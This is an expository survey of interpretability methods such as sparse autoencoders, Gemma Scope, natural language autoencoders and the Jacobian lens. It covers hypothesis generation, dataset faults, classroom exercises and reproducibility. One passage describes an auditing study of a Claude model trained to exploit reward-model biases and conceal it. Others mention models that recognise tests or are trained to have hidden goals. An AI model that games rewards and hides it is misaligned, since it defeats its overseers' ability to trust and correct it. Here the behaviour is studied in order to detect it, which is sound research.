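The two Goodfire publications concern individual neurons. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, so better tools and newer models seem to have made a great difference. But he says the share depends on how many weak activations are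 included and what counts as a single job.

Tigges and colleagues report firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. Predictions of strong activations based on these descriptions were also accurate enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron.

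The 95% figure comes from comparisons with random text, so, as with SAE labels, it is weak evidence of how many relevant passages a neuron misses. The repair test is stronger evidence because it depends on how strongly the neuron activates at each token, though it also covers mainly high activations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects to the choice of test prompts because interpretability is supposed to explain and predict behaviour in unexpected situations.

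The sparsity result also looks different in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the 270M model to 21.5% in the 27B model, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. By comparison, transcoders with an L0 of 100 at each of the 27B model's 62 layers have about 6,200 active latents per token. The comparison favors the transcoders, since they would probably raise the loss by much more than 2.9% if they replaced every MLP at once. These neuron counts don't contradict Arora and colleagues, because a model may need 286,000 neurons to predict text well in general and far fewer to produce one particular answer.

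*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written under Anthropic's Fellows programme, looks at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, which links two inputs that seem unrelated. Its automatic description, based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

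They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. For the Dallas example, this suggests that a neuron graph might have a Texas group that is readable but large. Removing any single neuron from it would probably not change the answer.

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful as well as readable. They chose neurons by their descriptions and outputs, without labelled examples. Steering open models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model. As detectors, they usually performed worse than trained classifiers, as SAEs usually do, but they required no training.

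Little of this evidence comes from Gemma. *do we need sparsity afterall* describes about 20 hours of exploratory work on the raw neurons of Gemma 2 2B, which suggested that sparsity helps but isn't necessary for some limited causal experiments. The tools for a fuller comparison are improving. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* reports that the site added 8.6 million neurons from nine models on 9 November 2026. A student who has traced the Dallas prompt with transcoders could trace it again with neurons, count the nodes each graph needs to account for the same share of the influence, and see which graph better predicts the effect of swapping the state. The extra error that transcoders introduce is hard to justify unless their graph is clearly smaller or more accurate.

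## Generating hypotheses about models and datasets

Every test so far has started with a concept the student had already chosen. But suppose Gemma adds warnings to only some answers about drug doses, and the student doesn't know why. The student could rank latents by how much more active they are on questions that get warnings than on those that don't, then read the top labels. These might suggest an explanation the student wouldn't have thought of, such as that Gemma warns more often when the question mentions a child.

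### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are most useful for generating hypotheses. SAEs lost to simpler methods in studies where someone had named a concept in advance and the method had to detect it, steer towards it or make the model unlearn it. They did well when the task was to find an unknown concept, meaning one the researcher couldn't have identified beforehand as the answer to the question. For example, an editor understands surprise but may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

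They give two main reasons for using SAEs to generate hypotheses. The first is that an SAE's dictionary provides a list of candidate concepts when nobody has named one. Someone who can already name a concept has good alternatives, such as labelling examples for a probe or writing a prompt, but those methods are less suited to producing such a list. The second reason is that a latent's errors matter less in discovery. If a latent for protests misses half of all headlines about protests, a detector built on it will miss them too. A researcher who only wants the idea can read the latent's label, discard the latent, have someone mark every headline about a protest, and compare the marks with the clicks each headline received.

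Their main evidence is HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and others published in 2025 for finding what in a text predicts an outcome y, such as clicks. It trains an SAE on embeddings (one list of numbers per document) and then picks out the latents that predict y. One way to do this is LASSO, a regression that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where zᵢⱼ is the strength of latent j on document i. The second term pushes most of the weights wⱼ to exactly zero, which leaves a short list. For each latent on it, a language model compares documents on which the latent is very active with documents on which it is silent, and describes the difference. The description becomes the hypothesis. As *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) recounts, the method found that headlines about surprise get more clicks and that speeches in Congress mentioning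 illegal immigration are more often by Republicans.

According to Peng and colleagues, HypotheSAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic models, short word sequences, or using the embeddings without an SAE. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. This is a proper comparison on a task people care about, though Movva is also a joint first author of the position paper. HypotheSAEs doesn't use Gemma Scope. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) is closer to what the student would do, because it uses an SAE already trained on a language model's residual stream, which lets it work with small datasets.

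The other main study behind the argument is Anthropic's work on attribution graphs. After a Claude model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the second line began, and interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. Peng and colleagues describe no competing method in that case, so it shows that sparse dictionaries can lead to a discovery, but not that they are better at this than other methods.

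### Could a language model just read the texts?

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs against this alternative in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded every latent's highest strength on any token. To compare two sets of texts, they took the share of texts in each set on which a latent fired and subtracted one share from the other. When the sets had a known difference, such as film genre, the top five latents scored 0.75 to 0.8 for similarity to that difference, on a scale where 0.5 means related and 1 means the same.

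They then compared answers from different chat models to the same prompts. One hypothesis from the SAE method was that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. In the competing methods, a language model read matching answers and proposed differences, which it then summarised or grouped. For every hypothesis, a separate judge checked each answer for the proposed property. The SAE's hypotheses described larger differences on average, and the competing methods cost two to eight times as much. The SAE's hypotheses also passed the check more often in comparisons of many models, but about equally often in comparisons of two versions of one model or prompt.

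Another test looked for properties that tend to occur together. Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They scored each pair of latents by

NPMI = ln[p(i,j) / (p(i)p(j))] / −ln p(i,j)

where p(i) is the share of texts on which latent i fires and p(i,j) the share on which both fire. The score is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that only fire together. If one latent fires on four of the 1,000 texts and another on ten, including those four, the score is ln 100 / ln 250 ≈ 0.83. The SAE method recovered the hidden combinations. The language model found them in some orderings of the texts and missed them in others.

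The candidates need checking because, under the same formula, two latents that each fire on only one text get a perfect score of 1 if it happens to be the same text. The SAE had 61,521 labelled latents, which make about 1.9 billion pairs in which this could happen. Jiang and colleagues therefore had a judge mark the texts again for both concepts, without using the latents. The SAE's pairs generally held up better in this check than those from the language model or a topic model.

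These results favour SAEs, but the baseline was mostly Gemini 2.5 Flash, chosen in 2025 for its low cost, and a newer model might well do better. The SAE method also used language models to relabel its top 200 latents and summarise them. In effect, the comparison was between one language model given all the answers and another given an SAE's shortlist, and the shortlist worked better. Whether Gemma Scope would produce as good a shortlist from a much smaller model is still untested.

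Automatic labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a Gemma Scope latent that separated places in Italy from other places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A student searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed this latent, and trusting its label would have led to a false hypothesis.

### Faults in datasets

The most convincing discoveries with Gemma Scope so far concern data. For their test of harmful-intent detectors, Smith and colleagues took harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. After noticing the question-mark latent mentioned earlier, they examined the prompts and found that some Alpaca prompts were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. A detector could have scored well by treating the absence of a question as a sign of harm.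 Latents also revealed other differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks from linear probes alone, although reading the prompts by hand might have been enough.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a different kind of fault, wrong labels, in CoLA, a set of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Latent 369585 in a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents fires on ungrammatical text and matched the labels with an AUROC of 0.76. When they read the sentences labelled "grammatical" on which it fired, many were actually ungrammatical. They then had three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label on 25% of them. That probably overstates the error rate, since native speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels when the dataset's makers checked it.

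A third case was a dataset of texts written either by people or by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a probe on the last token could succeed without detecting anything about style.

In the last two cases, logistic regression on the raw activations led to the same conclusions. Where it disagreed with the CoLA labels, the labels were again mostly wrong, and the human-or-ChatGPT classifier responded most strongly to punctuation when the team ran it on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text. Simpler methods can therefore match SAEs here too, on a task where the answer was unknown. But the team tried them after the latents had revealed the faults. A pattern in a list of examples is easier to notice when you know what to look for,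 so this doesn't prove that anyone would have found the faults that way first.

The grammar latent did have one apparent advantage. On the sentences with wrong labels, it was right more often than logistic regression or a probe with 128 latents. This makes sense, because those classifiers had learned from the faulty labels. However, all three had about the same accuracy on the corrected labels overall. If a is a method's accuracy on the mislabelled quarter and b its accuracy on the rest, then

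overall accuracy = 0.25a + 0.75b

A latent that is 12 points better on the first group must be 4 points worse on the second to reach the same total. Among 1,000 sentences, it would flag 30 more real errors and 30 more correct labels. That may be a good trade for someone who plans to read every flagged sentence, but not for someone who wants to correct the labels automatically.

### Why a small Gemma model can check data for a larger one

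The question-mark latent helped researchers learn about the prompts, whether or not Gemma itself made any use of question marks. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore run a dataset through Gemma 2 to learn about the data before training something on a larger model that has no SAE. Jiang and colleagues similarly used Llama to analyse answers from Grok-4.

Some of the earlier criticisms of SAEs matter much less for generating hypotheses. A latent that fires on a single word, like the "Stark" latent in a model with random weights, is weak evidence of what a model learned, but it may still help the student find a word that appears in only one half of a dataset. It also doesn't matter much if an SAE trained with another seed would lack that latent, because the student will check the data directly.

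A small model used to read a dataset can't flag a subtle error in a proof if it doesn't represent the difference between a valid step and an invalid one. When it does find a fault, the student still doesn't know whether the larger model would learn from it. To find out, they would have to train the larger model with and without the fault, or at least test it on examples where the fault is absent.

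### A study of fine-tuning with Gemma Scope 2

Discoveries about a model are harder to check. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (May 2026), Chopra used Gemma Scope 2 to look for what changes in the chat version of Gemma 3 1B when it is fine-tuned on one task. The study covered four fine-tuned models, each trained on a different task: judging whether one sentence follows from another, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. Chopra ran the same texts through the model before and after training and compared the activations at layers 7, 13 and 22.

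The raw activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, while the similarity of the latents fell as low as 0.557. Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a large change in meaning. But a similarity of 0.96 is not as high as it sounds. For two activations of equal length, it means that the difference between them is

√(2 − 2 × 0.96) ≈ 0.28

times as long as either. JumpReLU can also turn a small change near a threshold into a latent switching on or off. To see whether fine-tuning does anything special, Chopra would need to add random vectors of the same size to the original activations and measure how far the latents' similarity falls. The study has no such control.

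To identify the latents involved, Chopra found the main directions in which the activations had moved, pushed the original activations along each one, and counted the latents that switched on or off. For each direction that flipped unusually many latents, Chopra took the ten that flipped most often, fetched their labels from Neuronpedia, and had a language model sort them into seven categories.

This led to the claim that safety training mainly affects early layers. Safety training had 30 flipped latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, and no other task had more at layer 7. However, the procedure lists ten latents per unusual direction, so these totals reflect three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Directions are also judged unusual only relative to others at the same layer, so the totals don't measure how much each layer changed. Chopra's similarity figures suggest that the later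 layer changed more, since the latents' similarity after safety training was 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22.

Another claim is that fine-tuning disrupts latents for computer code even when the task involves no code. At layer 22, the evidence for this is four of ten labels for the sentence task and five of twenty for mathematics. The mix of categories also depends on which SAE is used. For tool calling at the same layer, the share of latents in the catch-all category for unrelated concepts fell from 42.5% with the narrowest SAE to 12% with the widest.

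Latent similarity fell in all four tasks and at three SAE widths, so the finding is consistent, though hard to interpret. The claims about safety and code are still hypotheses. A student could test the safety claim without an SAE by copying only the early layers of the safety-trained model into the original and measuring how often it refuses harmful requests, then doing the same with the later layers. If the early layers alone produced most of the added refusals in several training runs, that would be much better evidence for the claim.

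### Newer discovery tools

In 2026 Anthropic published two tools that compete with SAEs for this kind of work and also run on open models. The first replaces an SAE's latents with sentences. To build a natural language autoencoder (NLA), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation h in words and another copy, R, to rebuild the activation from the description d. Training minimises the average of

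‖h − R(d)‖²

R receives only the description, so a good description has to contain information about the activation. Both copies first train on summaries written by a Claude model, which keeps the descriptions readable. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The team's best example is an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before anything in the prompt had suggested it. The team suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with the answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples, which confirmed the idea without relying on the NLA.

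NLAs also produce false claims. For a text on Korean history, one description named a historical source that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more often true than those that appeared once. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, so they tested claims about the model's internal state indirectly. For example, mentions of being tested were more common in descriptions from safety tests than in those from real conversations, and became less common after the team made the tests more realistic.

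They also ran an auditing contest that bears on Peng and colleagues' argument. A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned from invented research about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover this root cause of the model's behavior. Agents with an NLA could find it without access to the training data, but SAEs did not reliably help in any configuration. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that linked them.

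The root cause was an unknown concept, so the distinction between known and unknown concepts can't fully explain when SAEs succeed. The SAE's dictionary also has to contain the answer. In earlier work by Bricken and others, agents did succeed with an SAE whose training data included the invented research. The NLA had the advantage of starting as a copy of the model under investigation, so its descriptions may have drawn on what that copy remembered as well as on the activation.

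The second tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it through one matrix per layer:

J = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)], for t′ ≥ t

The derivative measures how a small change in the activation at token t affects the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. J is the average of this derivative over many tokens and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the highest-scoring tokens included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

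Anthropic tested the lens mainly by intervention. On questions that take several steps, swapping the direction for one unspoken intermediate concept with the direction for another could change the answer. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, finds these results compelling and reports replicating several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. It judges the lens to be about as useful as SAEs, good for suggesting hypotheses but less good for confirming them. In Anthropic's auditing test, the lens did somewhat better than SAEs and matched NLAs in some settings, though it did much worse at explaining language switching.

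One commenter on the review had tested the lens on a model that followed hints without saying so, after fixing the analysis in advance. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behaviour, while a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the commenter had required to count the lens as better. So the lens, too, may offer little beyond the text itself on some tasks.

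| Tool | What the student reads | Likely problem | Cost for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Labels of active latents | The concept has no latent, or the label is wrong | High, but Gemma Scope is ready-made |
| NLA | A few sentences per activation | Invented details | 1.5 days on 16 H100s for the main training stage on Gemma 3 27B |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of single tokens | The concept needs more than one token | Low: the replication used 25 prompts |

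In October 2026, Anthropic released an improved version, the J++ lens, which fits separate matrices to different clusters of activations and gives less weight to the noisy ones. Its results are preliminary. The *jacobian lens* collection has ready-fitted lenses for specific models, which people can explore on Neuronpedia. I would start with Gemma Scope to compare large sets of texts, because SAE latents are easy to count, and with the lens to examine a single puzzling answer, because its output is quick to read. Agreement between tools is encouraging, but they all use the same activations and can share the same mistakes.

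### Exploring on one half and testing on the other

The student needs separate data to test a hypothesis, whichever tool they used to generate it. Suppose they have 2,000 questions about drug doses and Gemma's answers.

1. **Split the questions at random.** Versions of the same question go into the same half. The student puts the second half away without reading it.
2. **Explore the first half freely.** They can rank latents, try several layers, relabel anything that looks odd and discard ideas. They should also ask a good language model to read the same half and suggest explanations.
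3. **Write the predictions down.** Say the student keeps five ideas from latents and five from the language model. Each one needs a definition that someone could apply without seeing a latent, such as "the question says that the medicine is for someone under 18", and a direction, such as "more warnings". The student also fixes the statistical test and the smallest difference worth reporting.
4. **Mark the second half without the SAE.** People or a language model read only the questions and decide whether each definition applies. They see neither the latents nor Gemma's answers, and they don't know which method suggested the idea.
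5. **Run the planned tests and report all ten results**, including the failures.

The split is necessary because a search through thousands of latents turns up some that match by chance. Chance matches are much easier to correct for when testing only ten written predictions. If all ten were false and the tests were independent, the probability that at least one passed at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. Testing each at the 0.5% level lowers this to about 0.05.

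Imagine that 120 questions in the second half mention a child and 880 don't. Gemma adds a warning to 102 of the first group (85%) and 616 of the second (70%). The difference of 15 points has a standard error of

√(0.85 × 0.15/120 + 0.70 × 0.30/880) ≈ 0.036

so it is more than four standard errors from zero, and the threshold for ten predictions is about 2.8. The hypothesis passes. If the language model suggested it too, though, the student can't credit the SAE with the discovery. Comparing how many of each method's five ideas pass gives a rough idea of whether the SAE was worth using, but five is too few to show that one method is generally better.

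The result could also arise because questions about children are longer or involve riskier drugs. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to account for such known differences when searching for latents. The student can test Gemma more directly by changing only the patient in each question, from "my son, who is 9" to "my husband, who is 39", and counting the warnings again. If the warning rate drops by a similar amount, mentioning a child does make Gemma warn more often, regardless of what the latent that suggested the idea represents.

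## Teaching and repeatable reference results on small models

The student in these examples is invented, but real students can do nearly all of this work because Gemma Scope is free, DeepMind has already done the expensive training, and the smaller models run on ordinary hardware. For the same reasons, Gemma Scope is useful to researchers who want a result that others can repeat exactly.

### What students can use

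A beginner needs only a browser to use Neuronpedia, whose *Introduction* describes its tools as free and requiring no setup or GPU. Students can search more than 50 million latents and other directions, either by the meaning of the labels or by running their own text through a model. They can also steer a model and set the strength, temperature and random seed, so two students can check that they get the same answer. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of the site's code and 4 terabytes of data, which a course could use to run its own copy.

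Google PAIR's interactive introduction includes a map of 16,384 Gemma Scope latents, grouped by the similarity of their labels. Many concern programming. Google PAIR introduces the map by asking what features the model uses "to reason". This makes it a good first test for a class, because the labels can show what the dictionary contains but not which latents the model relies on.

Students who can program a little can go on to notebooks, which run in a browser on a remote GPU. McDougall and colleagues provide one for loading and using the Gemma Scope 2 tools. Decode Research's *SAELens*, the library most people use to load SAEs, includes tutorials on analysing a released SAE and training a new one. One tutorial uses artificial data, so students can compare the learned dictionary with the true features, which nobody can do for Gemma.

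The fullest course material comes from ARENA, a London programme that trains people for technical work in AI safety. Its *Intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders colab* describes exercises in which students rebuild a latent's dashboard piece by piece, search for latents in a known circuit, trace connections between latents, and train small SAEs. The notebooks are self-contained and come with solutions, so people can work through them alone. Google DeepMind said when it released Gemma Scope 2 that the ARENA exercises would switch to the new suite.

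Memory is the main hardware limit. Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion parameters, which take up 5.2 GB at two bytes each. An SAE with 16,384 latents has 2 × 16,384 × 2,304 ≈ 75 million encoder and decoder weights, which take up 0.3 GB at four bytes each. Both fit easily on a 16 GB GPU, the size that Google Colab has usually offered for free. Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 GB, and an SAE with 262,144 latents adds 5.4 GB, which leaves little room for anything else. The 27B model needs 54 GB even without an SAE, so a class would have to rent a data-centre GPU or use Neuronpedia.

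### An exercise with a linear probe and shuffled labels

A class can learn both the method and its limits by finding a latent that detects a property and then trying to detect that property more accurately with another method. This exercise is a small version of the comparison that led Smith and colleagues to cut back their SAE research, but it uses a harmless property instead of harmful intent.

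1. **Write the prompts.** Twenty students each write five questions about drug doses and five near misses, such as questions about the salt in a soup. The teacher puts ten students' prompts in a search half and the other ten students' prompts in a test half, so one person's habits of phrasing can't appear in both. Someone translates the test half into French.
2. **Find a latent.** Using Gemma 2 2B and the SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 12, the class records each latent's highest strength on each prompt and ranks the latents by AUROC on the search half. Each student labels the winner and writes down a prediction of its score on the test half.
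3. **Train a linear probe** on the same layer's activations, averaged over each prompt's tokens. The probe may use only the search half.
4. **Shuffle the labels** in both halves and repeat steps 2 and 3 from the beginning.
5. **Score everything on the test half**, in English and in French.

The AUROCs might look like these invented ones:

| | Search half | Test half | Test half in French |
|---|---|---|---|
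| Best latent | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Linear probe | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Best latent, shuffled labels | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Linear probe, shuffled labels | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The last row usually surprises people. The probe separates the search half perfectly even though the labels are meaningless. To give each of the 100 prompts the right score, the probe's weights w have to satisfy

w·xᵢ = yᵢ, for i = 1 to 100

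Fitting the probe means solving 100 equations with 2,304 unknowns, so a solution exists for any labels unless some prompts' activations are linear combinations of others. A strong penalty on the weights can stop the probe from reaching that solution. The best latent can't fit noise as well, because the class can only choose from 16,384 fixed latents. Comparing the two methods on the search half alone would therefore favour the probe for a reason unrelated to drug doses. On the test half, both methods' scores on shuffled labels return to about 0.5.

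With these numbers, the latent clearly responds to something connected with drug doses, but the class didn't need an SAE to detect them. The second conclusion is less certain, because with 50 prompts of each kind, a score of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the probe's lead of 0.06 might disappear with another set of prompts. If the latent scores higher instead, the class can check whether a better-tuned probe closes the gap.

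The French column tests the label. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran this kind of test properly with Gemma Scope 2 and labels from Neuronpedia, using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. In Gemma 3 27B, latents labelled with a topic missed the same content up to four times as often in Serbian as in an English paraphrase. Serbian has two alphabets, and converting between them changes only the script, but the latents still missed up to 1.35 times as many cases in Cyrillic as in Latin letters. The fourfold figure is an upper bound, because Karne chose latents that had already fired on the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase. The SAEs also had an L0 of only 10 to 20, and latents in very sparse SAEs tend to miss cases anyway. The comparison between alphabets avoids the selection problem, though, and none of the labels mentioned a difference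 between scripts.

A teacher could add a blind round. Half of the students get the top snippets for the latent that won with the real labels, half get those for a latent that won with shuffled labels, and every student explains what their latent has to do with drug doses. Some students in the second group will probably give a convincing explanation.

### Evidence on learning

There is no good evidence yet that working with Gemma Scope makes people better at judging interpretability research. The closest evidence is from ARENA's course surveys. In the most recent course, from May to June 2026, 26 participants rated their own skill in mechanistic interpretability out of ten. The average rose from 3.7 to 6.4, and confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9. In the January 2026 course, these averages rose from 3.7 to 7.0 and from 4.2 to 8.7. In an earlier group, the average rating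 for interpretability rose from 3.7 to 6.1.

These are self-ratings by people who had won places on a competitive course, with no comparison group or test of skill. SAEs were only one topic in a week that also covered building a transformer, linear probes and attribution graphs. Several participants in the latest course found that week too intense, and some said they got through only about half of the material. Participants estimated that learning it on their own would have taken 2.4 weeks, which suggests that they found the teaching useful.

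Students' confidence is a particularly poor measure of what they learned, because a student who has just watched a probe fit random labels might reasonably feel less confident than before. A better test would be to give students a short SAE study with several planted faults, such as a missing baseline or a feature label checked only on top-activating examples, and count how many they find before and after the course. Comparing them with students who spent the same time on linear probes would show whether the SAE material adds anything.

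### Repeating a result exactly

Gemma Scope also gives researchers a fixed reference. Anyone who has downloaded a version of Gemma and an SAE can keep using the same weights, whereas a company can update or withdraw a model that people reach only through its website. Every latent has a number, so two laboratories that discuss latent 6510 of a particular SAE mean the same direction and threshold. If they run the same tokens through the same model, they should get the same activation strengths, apart from rounding differences.

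When a latent's value is close to its threshold, rounding could make it fire on one computer but not on another that stores numbers at a different precision. These differences should be rare and affect only weak activations, but they are a good reason to record the precision.

Chanin measured benchmark noise through repeated runs on one released Gemma Scope SAE, with the reuse of stored activations turned off so that every run was independent. Because the SAE was fixed, any variation in the scores had to come from the test. Training a new SAE for every run would have added variation from differences between the SAEs. He repeated the measurements on three other released SAEs, across several model families, and found a similar pattern of noise. Other researchers can download the same Gemma Scope SAE to check his numbers or measure the noise of a new test.

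Repeating a result exactly doesn't show that its interpretation is right. Anyone can load Kantamneni and colleagues' latent for places in Italy, confirm that it works, and find the same wrong label on it. Repeating the lookup adds no evidence for the label, however many laboratories do it, because each one copies the same mistaken description.

A latent's interpretation score is less fixed than the latent itself. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 latents per experiment on Pythia 160M and on Apertus 8B, a larger open model. They varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the language model that wrote the explanations, and the wording of the explanations. For each change they calculated

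ICC = σ²(between latents) / (σ²(between latents) + σ²(within a latent))

On the test of whether a latent fires on a passage, lasting differences between latents accounted for 82% and 93% of the variation in scores in the two models when the explanations were reworded, so wording made little difference. When new examples were drawn from the same collection, those differences accounted for only 18% and 7%. In Pythia, about four fifths of the variation came from which examples were drawn.

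The average score over all latents hardly changed between draws, but the ranking did. The ten best latents on one draw and the ten best on another shared about as many latents as chance would predict, which is 10 × 10/250 = 0.4 for a set of 250. The SAEs weren't from Gemma Scope, and the passages were only 32 tokens long, so the exact figures may not carry over. But a student who picks a latent for its high score should score it again on a new draw before using it.

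### What a report must state

Other people can repeat a study only if they know exactly what the student ran. The entries in the middle column are invented.

| State | For example | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 4B, chat version | The base version has different weights |
| SAE and latent | Gemma Scope 2, residual stream, latent 81204 | The same number in another SAE is a different latent |
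| Layer | 17, counting from zero | Some people count from one |
| Width and exact L0 | 262,144 latents, L0 of 47 | Both affect which cases a latent misses |
| Prompt template | The full text, including system prompt and turn markers | Small changes can alter the result |
| Software | Library versions and numerical precision | Loading and rounding can differ |
| Latents examined | All ranked, the top 30 read | A wider search finds more chance matches |
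| Seeds | For splits, training and generated text | Others can then repeat the random choices |
| Baselines | Linear probe and shuffled labels, with scores | The latent's score means little alone |
| Failed attempts | Layers 9 and 22, and two abandoned labels | The best of many tries looks better than it is |

Even official pages can be inconsistent about which model a latent comes from. Google DeepMind's announcement of Gemma Scope 2 attributes its example latents, such as feature 50705 at layer 53, to the 27B chat model and, further down, to the 270M chat model. The 27B model must be the right one, since the 270M model has only 18 layers. If the latent had been at layer 12, which both models have, readers couldn't have told from the layer number which attribution was right.

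The name of an L0 class is also not enough to specify L0, because the announcement gives the largest of the three classes as 90 to 150, which differs from the range that McDougall and colleagues give on the model card. This matters especially for SAELens users working with the original suite, where some SAEs have names such as "layer_12/width_16k/canonical" that don't include an L0. Version 6 of SAELens also changed how the library loads SAEs, so old code may need changes before it runs.

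The prompt template can matter more than any of these. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* cites a study of sentiment circuits in Gemma 2 2B in which a method improved the F1 score by 37.19 points with one template and by 2.96 with another. The first template may have left more room for improvement, but the results don't establish why the gains differed. Reporting only one of the templates would give readers a very different impression of the method.

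Failed attempts are the easiest item to leave out. If the student tries four layers, two widths and three values of L0, they have run 24 searches, and readers can't allow for chance matches if they see only the successful one.

### Do findings on small models carry over to larger ones?

The main argument against relying on small models is that they lack much of the behaviour that safety researchers care about. In their pragmatic vision, Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind write that most existing interpretability methods struggle with large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought. Newer models also show behaviour that earlier ones didn't, such as recognising when they are being tested. Studying Gemma 2 2B can't explain behaviour that the model doesn't show. McDougall and colleagues give safety problems that "only arise in larger, modern LLMs" as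 a reason for releasing tools for models up to 27B.

Long reasoning is hard to study with these tools even in a small model. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so a decision can develop over thousands of tokens and several tool calls. In a run of 10,000 tokens, an SAE with an L0 of 50 produces 500,000 activations at just one layer. An attribution graph covers a single next-token prediction for one prompt, so anyone explaining the whole run would have to decide which of the 10,000 predictions mattered.

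Researchers can train open models to show some of the behaviour they lack. The DeepMind team points to work that trained models to recognise tests and to have hidden goals. Because the researchers put the behaviour there, they know what a correct explanation should contain, which they rarely know for a frontier model. But deliberately trained behaviour may work differently from behaviour that arises by itself.

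The other reply is that some mechanisms recur across model sizes, and there is decent evidence of this for basic ones. Karne measured how much the sets of active latents overlapped when two texts shared only their meaning. Averaged over the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase shared 39% of the latents active on either text, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. The overall pattern also appeared in the 1B and 12B models and in Llama 3.1 8B, which has SAEs from a different team. Ferrando and colleagues' latents for known and unknown names also worked in three models, though more weakly in the two larger ones.

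Other results depend on the model. Farrell and colleagues found that steering along random directions worked as well as steering along their chosen latents in Gemma 2B, but much worse in Gemma 2 2B, a model of similar size. Hatua and colleagues found that unlearning became more precise with wider dictionaries in two models, but less precise in GPT-2 Small. Either team could have drawn the wrong general conclusion if it had tested only one model.

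Most of the evidence on circuits comes from small models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined whether a model uses the same circuit for different examples of a task, and different circuits for different tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of SAE latents were more consistent across examples than circuits of neurons on five of six tasks, but far less consistent than circuits of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The largest model in the study had 4 billion parameters, and the pattern might not hold in larger models, which could have room for a stable, separate circuit for each task. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), which traces SAE circuits in GPT-2 Small, explicitly does not claim that its observations transfer unchanged to larger or more modern models.

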